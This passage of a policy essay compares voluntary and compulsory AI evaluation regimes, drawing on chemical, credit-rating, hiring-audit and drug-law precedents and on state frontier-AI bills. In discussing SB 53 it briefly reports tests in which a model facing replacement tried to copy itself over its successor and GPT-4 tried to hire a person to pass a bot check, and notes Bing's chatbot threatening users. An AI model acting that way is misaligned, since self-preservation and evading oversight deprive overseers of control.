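The second version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), followed on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning openness about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, explains that the override would reach only the functions that the federal law would itself perform.

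That preemption is narrower than in the June draft, and some earlier critics welcomed the change. Nat Purser, who had concerns about the earlier draft, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But audits are one of the three areas where the new version would preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's account of section 9(b) mentions no end date. If there is none, a state that wanted stricter audits could be worse off than under the June draft, which set a date for the states' power to return.

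States would keep some powers over AI. PRIA's *HR9925*, a summary by a company that tracks legislation, lists general laws that don't single out AI developers, rules for people who use AI, protection of minors, and the terms on which a state buys products. A state could still demand the test on the 40 practice machines before buying a model. California could probably keep its child-safety audits of chatbots too.

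On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a third version, which would make the federal standard a minimum rather than a maximum. Stronger protections in state law would remain in force. By 29 November, the sponsors had not released the full text.

Suppose a state wants auditors to run the test on the 40 machines twice a year, including for models a developer uses only internally. The table shows what would happen under each version.

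| Version | What states lose | What happens to the new audit law |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Power to regulate AI development, for three years | The state waits, and hopes that Congress doesn't extend the block |
| July bill | Power to add duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | The state can't pass it, but can put the test in its own purchasing contracts |
| November summary | Power to keep laws weaker than the federal one | The law stands if it is more protective than the federal rule |

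The meaning of "more protective" could still be disputed. Testing twice a year is stricter than testing once, but it is much less clear whether a state is more protective if it requires auditors from its own register when federal law requires federally licensed ones. A developer could argue in court that the state rule was merely different. Federal medical privacy rules set a similar floor, and they define at some length what makes a state law "more stringent". The full text of Trahan's bill will need a comparable definition, and it will need to specify who decides whether a state rule meets it.

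The July bill also contains a less noticed limit on the federal government. The Secretary of Commerce would be the only federal official who could restrict an advanced model because it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could do so by emergency order, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, but would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. This would have given Anthropic some of the predictable procedure it wanted when the government ordered it to restrict access to Fable 5. It would also leave the public dependent on one official's willingness to act, although another agency might still find different grounds for a restriction.

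Obernolte and Trahan will have to start again in January, when bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse and Democrats take control of the House. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the industry would accept a federal minimum, since companies could still face different rules in every state that went further. If it would not, the clause that made Trahan's bill acceptable to the states may lose the bill business support.

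### A voluntary order and a compulsory deadline

Two days before the June draft appeared, Trump signed an executive order that set up federal reviews of new advanced models. Developers choose whether to give the government access, and the order creates no licensing system, so a company that declines can still release its model.

A president can tighten an order like this by replacing it without asking Congress, but the next president can cancel it just as easily. The order also didn't prevent the government from using stronger powers elsewhere. The binding order on Fable 5 came only ten days later, although some companies had hoped that a voluntary process would protect them from compulsory measures.

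The American AI Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make review compulsory. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The bill as written is stricter than the order, but its strictness in practice would depend on the size of the reviewing staff. If an agency can test four models a quarter and developers submit ten, most may reach the public without a completed review. A later government could weaken the system by cutting the agency's budget, without changing the text.

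Without a deadline, an official could stop a release indefinitely by never reaching a decision, and the developer would have nothing to appeal against. The United States used a similar rule for new industrial chemicals from 1976. A manufacturer notified the Environmental Protection Agency and could normally go ahead after 90 days if the agency had not acted. Congress made this default stricter 40 years later, in 2016, by requiring the agency to reach a finding on each new chemical before the manufacturer could go ahead.

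Congress could choose a middle option, in which an unfinished review extends the deadline once or allows release only to a limited group of customers, the kind of release OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Congress could also require the agency to publish how many models got through because it ran out of time. Voters and legislators could then see, before something went wrong, whether the review was working.

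### Colorado removes its testing duties

Legislators who can tighten a law can also loosen it. In 2024, Colorado passed a law on AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan. It would have required companies to assess those systems for discrimination, and a court would have presumed that a company that followed the rules had taken reasonable care. Legislators postponed the law until the end of June 2026, then rewrote it in May 2026 and removed the assessment duties before they took effect.

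Colorado's case doesn't fit what either supporters or critics of built-in evaluations expect. Supporters expect a first rule to make later ones easier, but Colorado's first rule shrank. Its testing rule was also easy to remove, although critics expect such rules to become hard to remove as people come to depend on them. The timing probably explains much of this, because the duties hadn't started and few people could yet have come to depend on them.

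Dependence on a rule can therefore protect a useful rule as well as entrench a weak one. A legislature that wants testing to last would be safest making the duty to test hard to repeal and the test itself easy to change. It could put the duty in a statute with an early starting date, and leave the tasks and thresholds to an agency that must review them every year.

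## Does a mild scheme take the place of a stricter one?

A mild scheme can prevent a stricter law even if nothing in its text forbids one. If voters, campaigners and officials see companies running tests and conclude that a law is no longer worth the effort, perhaps nobody will propose one. This is hard to prove because there is no failed amendment or hostile testimony to point to. The best evidence comes from experiments on how people respond to voluntary schemes, and from other industries where mild rules have been in place for decades, long enough to judge whether they worked.

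### Voluntary programmes and the demand for law

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can avoid a strict environmental law by taking modest voluntary steps. They ran experiments on voters, government officials and activists, whom they reached with help from the conservation group Audubon. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

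The results for activists and officials give critics of mild schemes the most reason to worry. Voters may know little about an industry, but activists and officials who work on environmental policy have heard many corporate promises, and modest programmes still swayed them. The finding about full participation suggests that an accord signed by a whole industry would reduce demand for law more than one company's policy would.

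But the participants were answering researchers' questions. In a real dispute, the companies' opponents would attack the offer as inadequate, which might undo some of the effect. The experiments also don't show that people were wrong to settle for less, since a modest programme that starts now may be better than a strict law that never passes. Few other researchers have studied whether private schemes change what voters want. Dana and Nadler, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, describe this work, which covered six environmental issues, as a notable exception.

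Regulators may also respond to a voluntary effort by demanding more. According to *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2016), a company that cleans up substantially on its own may prevent legislation, but if a law passes anyway, the regulator knows what the company can do and may require more of it. An AI developer that runs a difficult test voluntarily takes a similar risk, because it can no longer argue that the test is impossible.

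### What is known about public opinion on AI

Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on AI companies' commitments. The nearest is probably *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which people in seven countries judged regulations with varying features. On average, respondents preferred government authority to private authority, and safety to innovation. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, while Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. People who trusted technology firms were not significantly more or less likely to support regulation.

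That last result is weak evidence against the idea that companies can reduce demand for law simply by earning trust. It compares people who already differ in how much they trust companies, so it can't show how a given person would react to news of a voluntary test.

Many Americans also distrust AI companies' proposals. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% of adults said the companies' own proposals for regulation were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% said they were meant mainly to protect the public. The survey also found that 89% wanted compulsory disclosure of safety tests. This distrust might make voluntary schemes less reassuring. However, it is easy to agree with a pollster, and legislators will want to know how many of the 89% would change their vote over disclosure.

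A funder could learn much more from an experiment that told a random half of its participants about voluntary AI tests and then asked everyone about a bill to make such tests compulsory. Varying the description of the voluntary tests would show whether opinions of the bill depend on an outsider checking the results or on every leading developer taking part. Researchers could also ask legislative staff the same questions, since their opinions affect bills more directly.

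### When the public gains by settling

A mild scheme can leave the public better off even if it displaces a stricter rule. Suppose the strict rule would be worth 10 to the public, and a campaign for it would cost 4 and have an even chance of success. The campaign would bring 5 on average, for a net gain of 1. A mild scheme that takes the campaign's place therefore leaves the public better off if its net benefit is greater than 1.

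Now the companies volunteer a precaution worth 3. A successful campaign would replace it with a rule worth 10, an improvement of 7. With an even chance of success, the campaign would gain 3.5 on average, which is less than its cost of 4. The campaigners therefore don't go ahead, and the public keeps 3 instead of the 1 it could have expected from a campaign if the companies had volunteered nothing.

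The example simplifies a model from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998). Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for larger cuts, and companies lobby against them. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result.

The companies in the example don't need to offer as much as 3. If they offer 2, a campaign has an even chance of adding 8, so its expected gain equals its cost, and a slightly better offer will prevent it. The public still gains, because the offer also improves the result of campaigning. With a precaution worth *x* already in place, a campaign would leave the public with 1 + *x*/2 on average. If campaigners prefer to keep the offer, it must be worth at least that much, which is more than the original 1.

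How much the companies offer depends on how easily the public could organise against them. Under the table's assumptions, the companies lose 1 whenever the public gets something worth 1. They would then lose 5 on average from a campaign, so they won't offer more than 5 to avoid one.

| Cost of a campaign | Public's average gain if companies offer nothing | Offer needed to prevent a campaign | What happens | Public's average gain |
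|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0, since nobody campaigns | None | Companies offer nothing | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | Companies make the offer | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | Companies make the offer | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | Companies refuse, and the public campaigns | 3 |

When campaigning costs less, companies usually have to make a better offer to prevent a campaign. In the bottom row, however, they give up on preventing one, and the public ends up with 3 instead of 4. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn governments against automatically subsidising consumer groups. Under this model, AI evaluators could be useful even if no law passes, because their evidence makes it cheaper to campaign for one, and companies that fear a law may volunteer more.

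This argument depends on two assumptions in the model: the voluntary cut is binding, perhaps because a company has built it into its factory, and consumers can see how large it is. If the companies' offer looks worth 3 but is really worth 0.5, the campaigners still don't campaign, and the public gets 0.5 instead of 1. A promise that the company can later withdraw causes the same problem even if it was sincere, which is why it mattered that Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause.

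Even a genuine offer may be far from the best rule for society. Maxwell and colleagues find that lobbying produces too little pollution control, partly because each consumer would rather let others campaign, and that voluntary cuts can leave the total level of control even further from the ideal. In the model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

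The evidence for the model comes from American factories. Their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required the cuts. States where a larger share of people belonged to conservation groups had lower emissions per dollar of industrial output, which is consistent with companies responding to the threat of a law. But those states also differ in other ways, and the statistical controls may not have captured all of them.

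The cuts also came after a 1986 act of Congress that required companies to report their emissions of more than 300 toxic chemicals, which made it far easier for campaigners to see who was polluting. No comparable figures exist from before the reports began, so it's impossible to tell how much faster emissions fell afterwards. Still, the favourable case for voluntary action comes from an industry that the government forced to disclose its emissions.

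### Responsible Care

The same emissions reports later let outsiders check Responsible Care, one of the best-known voluntary schemes. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, launched it in October 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. The association was responding to a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, and to the industry's declining reputation. By 1990, only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% a decade earlier.

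The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They required a company to keep reducing its waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much. Each company set its own targets, graded its own progress and reported the grade to the association. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none for at least the first several years.

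In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted emissions by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for a plant of its size in the same part of the industry.

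Companies that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and polluted more than similar companies. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. In a stricter analysis that compared each company with its own earlier record, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That analysis was a weak test because it relied on only the companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme made members worse, and more confident that it didn't speed up their improvement.

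The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Progress sped up after Responsible Care began, but only among non-members. Perhaps the programme drew campaigners' attention to companies outside it. Or members may have reported their early emissions more fully than others, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

The study helps explain how a scheme like Responsible Care could leave the public with an offer worth 0.5 that looks worth 3, though it doesn't measure whether the scheme displaced a law. Membership made good and bad companies look alike, so a heavy polluter could join for the reputation and change little. Maxwell and colleagues also cite a 1990 claim that Union Carbide had already used the programme to justify refusing stricter practices.

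American nuclear power companies also had a voluntary scheme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which got much better results, according to research that King and Lenox discuss. It had fewer members, they competed less, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Plant managers therefore had good reason to take the institute's inspectors seriously, and the voluntary scheme and the strict regulator supported each other.

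Responsible Care later became stricter. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a compulsory security programme now included outside verification. So a mild scheme can become stricter without a law, but this one took more than a decade to do so, and the association kept control of it throughout. Lenox told the newspaper that the industry was getting cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

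The industry also agreed to a testing scheme, which is a closer parallel to AI evaluations. In October 1998, the US government, the trade association and an environmental group invited companies to screen widely used chemicals for hazards and publish the results. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Industry Commits To Screen 2,000 High-Volume Chemicals For Hazards*, companies had until December 1999 to volunteer, and the Environmental Protection Agency would order tests of any chemicals that nobody had volunteered to screen. Companies volunteered to screen most of them, but the agency didn't issue its first rule requiring tests of the rest until 2006, and that rule covered only 17 chemicals.

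### Credit ratings in financial rules

Credit ratings show how hard it can be to remove a private test from public rules. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's publish opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. In 1936, American bank regulators barred banks from buying speculative bonds and used the agencies' ratings to identify them. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. Rules for insurers and money-market funds came to rely on ratings too.

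This was sensible, because officials couldn't analyse thousands of bonds themselves and the ratings already existed. But by the 1970s, the companies issuing bonds were paying for the ratings, and the rules guaranteed demand for them. In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating to thousands of mortgage securities. It later downgraded 83% of them, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis.

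In 2010, Congress ordered federal agencies to review their rules within a year and replace any reliance on credit ratings with other standards. The SEC was still removing references to ratings in 2023.

- *Officials needed a substitute.* A regulator wants a measure that every bank applies in the same way. If banks judge their own bonds, they have a reason to judge generously, and small banks may not have the analysts to do it at all. Bank regulators eventually told banks to check whether a borrower had "adequate capacity" to meet its commitments, and banks could still use ratings to help them decide.
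- *Other rules assumed that ratings would be there.* The same 2010 law made it easier to sue agencies over ratings quoted in the documents used to sell bonds, so the agencies refused permission to quote them. But an SEC rule required some of those documents to include ratings. Sales of new bonds backed by car loans and similar debts stalled. Within days, the SEC let issuers leave the ratings out, and later it made that exemption indefinite.
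- *Private contracts had copied the rules.* Many pension funds had instructions to hold only bonds above a certain rating, and Congress's order didn't change those.

Credit ratings survived partly because they had a reasonable record of ranking ordinary company bonds by risk, even though they failed badly on mortgage securities. Congress acted only after a crisis, and even a direct order didn't quickly undo more than 70 years of reliance. Officials who set up a testing scheme should therefore decide how they would replace a test before other rules and contracts come to depend on it.

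### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City required outside tests but left employers to decide whether the law covered them. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to software that helps choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

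The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If it picks 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 50, or 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although it may still face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

The city's rules cover a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement or outweighs the other factors in a decision. An employer whose managers look at the scores but say they make up their own minds may conclude that the law doesn't apply, and nobody outside the company can easily check that conclusion.

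In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided their tool fell outside its definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds nothing can't tell which.

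In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% didn't reach the right department.

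Local Law 144 matches the critics' description of a weak rule that looks like oversight. That isn't enough to show that it displaced a better law, which might have had no real chance of passing anyway. The law has at least made its failures measurable. Anyone drafting the next one knows to define the covered tools more broadly, require employers to declare whether they use one, and give the enforcing department the staff to check.

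### How American drug law became stricter

American drug law moved from a mild rule to strict ones, but this took more than half a century, and both the regulator's existing staff and public scandals contributed. The 1906 law on adulterated and mislabelled drugs didn't require anyone to test a drug before selling it. By 1933, the FDA was pressing for a stronger law. Its staff assembled an exhibition of dangerous or useless products that the existing law couldn't stop, which journalists named the "Chamber of Horrors". Even so, the bill spent five years in Congress.

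In 1937, a company sold a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which was dissolved in a toxic chemical. Brundage and colleagues note that it killed over 100 people. FDA inspectors tracked down nearly all the remaining bottles, but they could legally seize them only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one didn't. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal ground to seize it. In 1938, Congress passed a law requiring makers of new drugs to submit evidence of safety before selling them.

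Under the 1938 law, a company could normally start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She repeatedly found the safety evidence inadequate, and each time the company had to submit more. By late 1961, doctors in Europe and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide but never went on general sale in the United States.

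Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mostly over prices, and had a bill that would also require proof that drugs worked. The bill was in trouble until newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed a version of it that October. The thalidomide scandal was about safety, but the law also required proof of efficacy because Kefauver's hearings had led to that requirement being in the bill before the scandal.

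Existing staff and legislators provided the evidence, the draft text and an official who had shown that review could work, and the disasters persuaded enough legislators to vote for it. Britain and West Germany had no equivalent review of new drugs when thalidomide went on sale, and both suffered far more from it than the United States did. Britain set up a voluntary review in 1963 and passed a full licensing law in 1968, while West Germany didn't require proof of safety and efficacy until a law of 1976. The comparison is rough because the countries differed in many other ways, but it suggests that an existing agency helps a country avoid some of the harm and legislate quickly afterwards.

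However, three decades passed between the weak 1906 law on labels and the law on safety. The 1906 law may have satisfied some people who would otherwise have demanded more, though we can't know whether a safety law would have come sooner without it. Supporters of AI evaluations who hope to get stricter rules faster need to explain what would speed up the process.

### When mild schemes lead to strict ones

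Public employees enforced the mild drug laws and could tell Congress exactly which products they had been unable to stop. Responsible Care had no such enforcers. The people who knew most about its weaknesses worked for companies that benefited from its reputation, and only a separate law, which forced factories to publish their emissions, allowed outsiders to discover that it wasn't working. New York's hiring law had officials to enforce it, but they received almost no complaints and missed most of the problems on the websites they checked.

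A mild scheme is therefore most likely to lead to a strict one if someone independent can see it failing, has a duty to say so, and won't lose their job or access for doing so. It also helps if the threat of law remains believable, as it did for the nuclear companies. A mild scheme is more likely to take the place of a strict one if the whole industry joins, outsiders can't measure results, and participants can leave or redefine their promises. The mild rule may also become too useful to remove if banks, insurers or other regulators start to use the test, as they did with credit ratings.

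AI resembles each of these cases in part.

| Case | What AI has in common with it | An important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Companies write their own policies and mostly judge their own compliance | Outside evaluators now check some of the companies' claims |
| Nuclear power scheme | Only a few companies matter most, and one company's accident could hurt them all | AI companies compete fiercely, and no regulator with comparable powers stands behind their promises |
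| Credit ratings | A handful of private evaluators produce judgements that officials would find convenient to borrow | Few binding rules depend on those judgements yet, so changing course is still cheap |
| Local Law 144 | Companies can publish a worrying result and carry on | Leading developers are few and well known, so they can't easily hide whether a rule covers them |
| Drug law | Public institutes employ people who can test the product | Those institutes can't block a release, and harm from AI may be harder to trace than a poisoned medicine |

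For now, AI companies' voluntary commitments are closest to Responsible Care. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, no outside body could demand a justification. The motive is similar too. An article in City Journal that favours self-regulation quotes the view that companies adopt it "in part to stave off federal or state intervention".

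AI also lacks anything as informative as the chemical emissions reports, which let King and Lenox measure what came out of the factories. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators each, using information that was public by the end of 2024. That is a reasonable way to check promises, but a company may score badly if it keeps good precautions secret, or better than it deserves if it describes poor ones well.

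A legislature that isn't ready to restrict AI models could still require developers to report certain facts in a standard form, such as how often their monitoring systems catch an agent exceeding its instructions. The emissions law required similar reporting for chemicals without limiting emissions. Evaluators, journalists and rival companies could then tell a real precaution from one that only looks good, and developers would have more reason to take real ones.

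Brundage and colleagues hope that AI audits can improve safety without a catastrophe happening first. Early American aviation law gives that hope some support. Industry leaders championed the first federal law, in 1926, because they thought aircraft couldn't reach their full commercial potential without federal safety standards. AI companies might reach a similar view if hospitals, banks and other cautious customers refused to buy models that no public body had checked. But Congress didn't substantially tighten aviation rules until decades later, after accidents that included the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon.

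## Have AI evaluations so far led to stricter law or stood in for it?

A commenter on the essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* called evaluators' work "often quite instrumental" in getting laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act passed. The commenter cited no documents, but the claim could be checked against records from legislators and governors, such as bill analyses, veto messages and speeches.

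The fact that laws followed tests proves little, because they also followed years of rapid progress in AI and heavy lobbying on all sides. Better evidence would be a bill analysis that relies on a test result, or a minister's statement that testing allows the law to wait, and there are examples of both.

### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which went further than any later state law on advanced models. Developers of the largest models would have had to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut a model down, assess its dangers before release and hire an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A new state board would have set auditing standards and updated the list of models covered.

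Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he would not accept a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He also objected that the bill picked out models by size and cost. He wrote that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored it could give the public "a false sense of security". His complaint about a bill that would have required testing is one that critics usually make about testing without law.

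The same message contains some of the clearest American evidence that an evaluator can stand in for a law. Newsom cited the US AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks, as an example of work already under way. He seems to have meant that the state had less need to act because experts were already working on the risks.

It is hard to say how much the institute mattered to Newsom's decision. He mentioned it near the end of his veto message, after his main objections and alongside risk studies by his own agencies. The bill also had powerful opponents, and San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that 165 companies and organisations registered against it. Newsom might well have vetoed it even if the institute had never existed. Still, the institute was a poor thing to rely on, because the federal government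 changed the institute's name and mission about eight months later.

### How test results got into SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to supply the analysis he had found missing. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced its successor, SB 53, in February 2025. He said he was "closely monitoring" the group's work, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. The group published its final report that June.

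*SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lets readers trace a test result into the text of the bill. The experts' report had quoted two documents that developers published with their models. Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed its early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

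The committee noticed that both companies had expressed their warnings as thresholds, while Wiener's bill mainly asked them to describe their tests and precautions. Wiener agreed to require developers to publish their thresholds, how they check them, and what they will do if a model crosses one. The signed law keeps a version of this requirement. The committee explained how the developers' own evaluations shaped this clause.

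The analysis also discusses outside evaluators, though less prominently. The committee described an experiment by Apollo Research in which a model due for replacement tried to copy itself over its successor. It also described GPT-4's attempt to hire a person to solve a puzzle that keeps bots off websites, in a test by the team that later became METR. The committee presented both as signs that AI systems can evade human oversight. It told legislators that experts disagree considerably about this risk, but didn't mention that Apollo, in the main version of its test, had told the model to pursue its goal at all costs. It isn't possible to tell from the analysis whether these examples changed any votes.

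SB 53 also turned voluntary promises into duties. Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already committed to safety tests and protocols, and that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. This is close to what Christiano expected in 2023.

However, legislators wrote only the lighter part into law. The experts had recommended independent third-party assessments, and the committee added a yearly audit of each large developer. The committee acknowledged complaints that AI auditing was a young field with few standards and poor access to models, but replied that governments should help create markets that serve the public good. It therefore kept the audits but postponed them until 2030 to give auditors time to prepare.

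By the time the Assembly voted in September, the audits were gone from the bill and the maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's office who had requested the late changes and why, and a spokesperson said the office was unable to answer.

Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced the signing and described the experts' report as based on "an empirical, science-based analysis", which echoes the demand in his veto message.

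SB 53 was stricter than existing California law, which placed no comparable duties on the largest developers, but it was much weaker than SB 1047. Industry noticed the difference, and Meta called the new law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

The committee's analysis suggests that existing tests did not cause the retreat. The objection it recorded was a shortage of good auditors, which is a reason to want more evaluators. But OpenAI did try to use voluntary testing as a substitute for the state's rules. In a letter to Newsom, it proposed that California treat a company as compliant if it followed a federal or international framework, and a voluntary agreement with the federal testing centre would have counted. California did not accept that as a general substitute for its law.

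### Do demands for evidence delay rules?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, use Newsom's veto as an example of a wider problem. Waiting for strong evidence before requiring disclosure can be self-defeating, because developers hold much of the evidence about their models and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the fault but never published an account of the decisions that had led to it. Other harms, such as subtle bias, are hard to measure in a laboratory, and many of the researchers who could study them work for the companies a law would affect or have taken money from them.

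Casper and colleagues compare this with campaigns to delay rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. They quote three requests for more evidence without attribution and ask readers to guess the subject of each. One comes from a doctor's testimony to Congress on tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from the 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047. The three sound alike, but a request for evidence can be reasonable even if tobacco companies once made a similar one. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp.

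Their solution is to separate two kinds of rule. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with an AI system, much as a food law might ban an ingredient. A process rule governs how developers go about their work, much as a food law might require nutrition labels. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is also a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence.

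Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including public institutes that evaluate models, a register of advanced systems, independent risk assessments and incident reports. Many of them require developers to keep records. Lawyers often advise companies against recording dangers, since an opponent could use the record in court. A legal duty to keep records would remove the option of leaving dangers unrecorded, and courts could then compare one developer's precautions with another's.

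Evaluators respond to the worry about delay by saying they can supply the evidence before any law passes. The history of SB 53 partly supports them. Google and OpenAI published their warnings without a legal duty, and the warnings reached the bill. But the companies chose what to disclose. The committee complained that developers' reports vary so much in detail that one model can look safer than another merely because of how much its developer wrote about it.

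Evaluations and process rules aren't really alternatives, since the 15 process rules listed by Casper and colleagues include independent testing. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, made much the same argument as Casper and colleagues when he called the bill's transparency rules "evidence-generating policy".

A legislator can check whether someone's demand for evidence is sincere by asking what evidence would be enough and what that person would then support. Newsom does fairly well on this test. He commissioned the analysis he had asked for and signed a law within a year of vetoing an earlier bill. But the law consisted almost entirely of process rules, while the vetoed bill also contained a ban.

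Casper and colleagues address a fear common in industry, that paperwork will lead to heavier regulation. They reply that this will happen only if the evidence persuades people, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. That is a good answer to industry, but they say little about the opposite risk, that a process rule might satisfy people who would otherwise have demanded a ban. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues give reason to worry about this, since modest programmes made voters, officials and activists less interested in strict rules.

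### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In September, San Francisco Public Press suggested that New York's bill might have withstood industry lobbying better than California's.

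That judgement held for less than three months. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, she negotiated changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The changes cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban on release. They also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, far shorter than California's 15 days.

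Accounts of New York's audit clause differ. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, writing before the law was amended, called third-party audits arguably the most significant difference between New York's law and SB 53. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes a single audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it. The amended text is worth checking before relying on the clause.

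Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, meaning those that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and use massive computing power to train their models. The audits start in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The full reports go to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, and the public gets a redacted summary.

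| Bill | Outcome | Outside audits | Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed, September 2024 | Yes | Yes | 30% of the cost of computing used in training, for a repeat offence |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed, September 2025 | No | No | $1 million |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed, December 2025 | Accounts differ | No | $3 million, for a repeat offence |
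| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed, July 2026 | Every year from 2028 | No | $3 million per violation |

The three signed laws get stricter over time, and audits have returned after California dropped them, but the ban on releasing a dangerous model has not returned. Supporters of evaluations can reasonably call this gradual progress. Someone who compares the laws with SB 1047 will say that they are still weaker than a bill California's legislature passed in 2024.

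Illinois also provides the most direct statement that existing auditors made a stricter rule possible. TechNet, the technology trade group, objected that the state would make private firms judge compliance without national standards or certification. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said legislators had checked whether anyone could do the work. They found "a developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms, as well as large accounting firms, so they were "comfortable keeping it in the bill".

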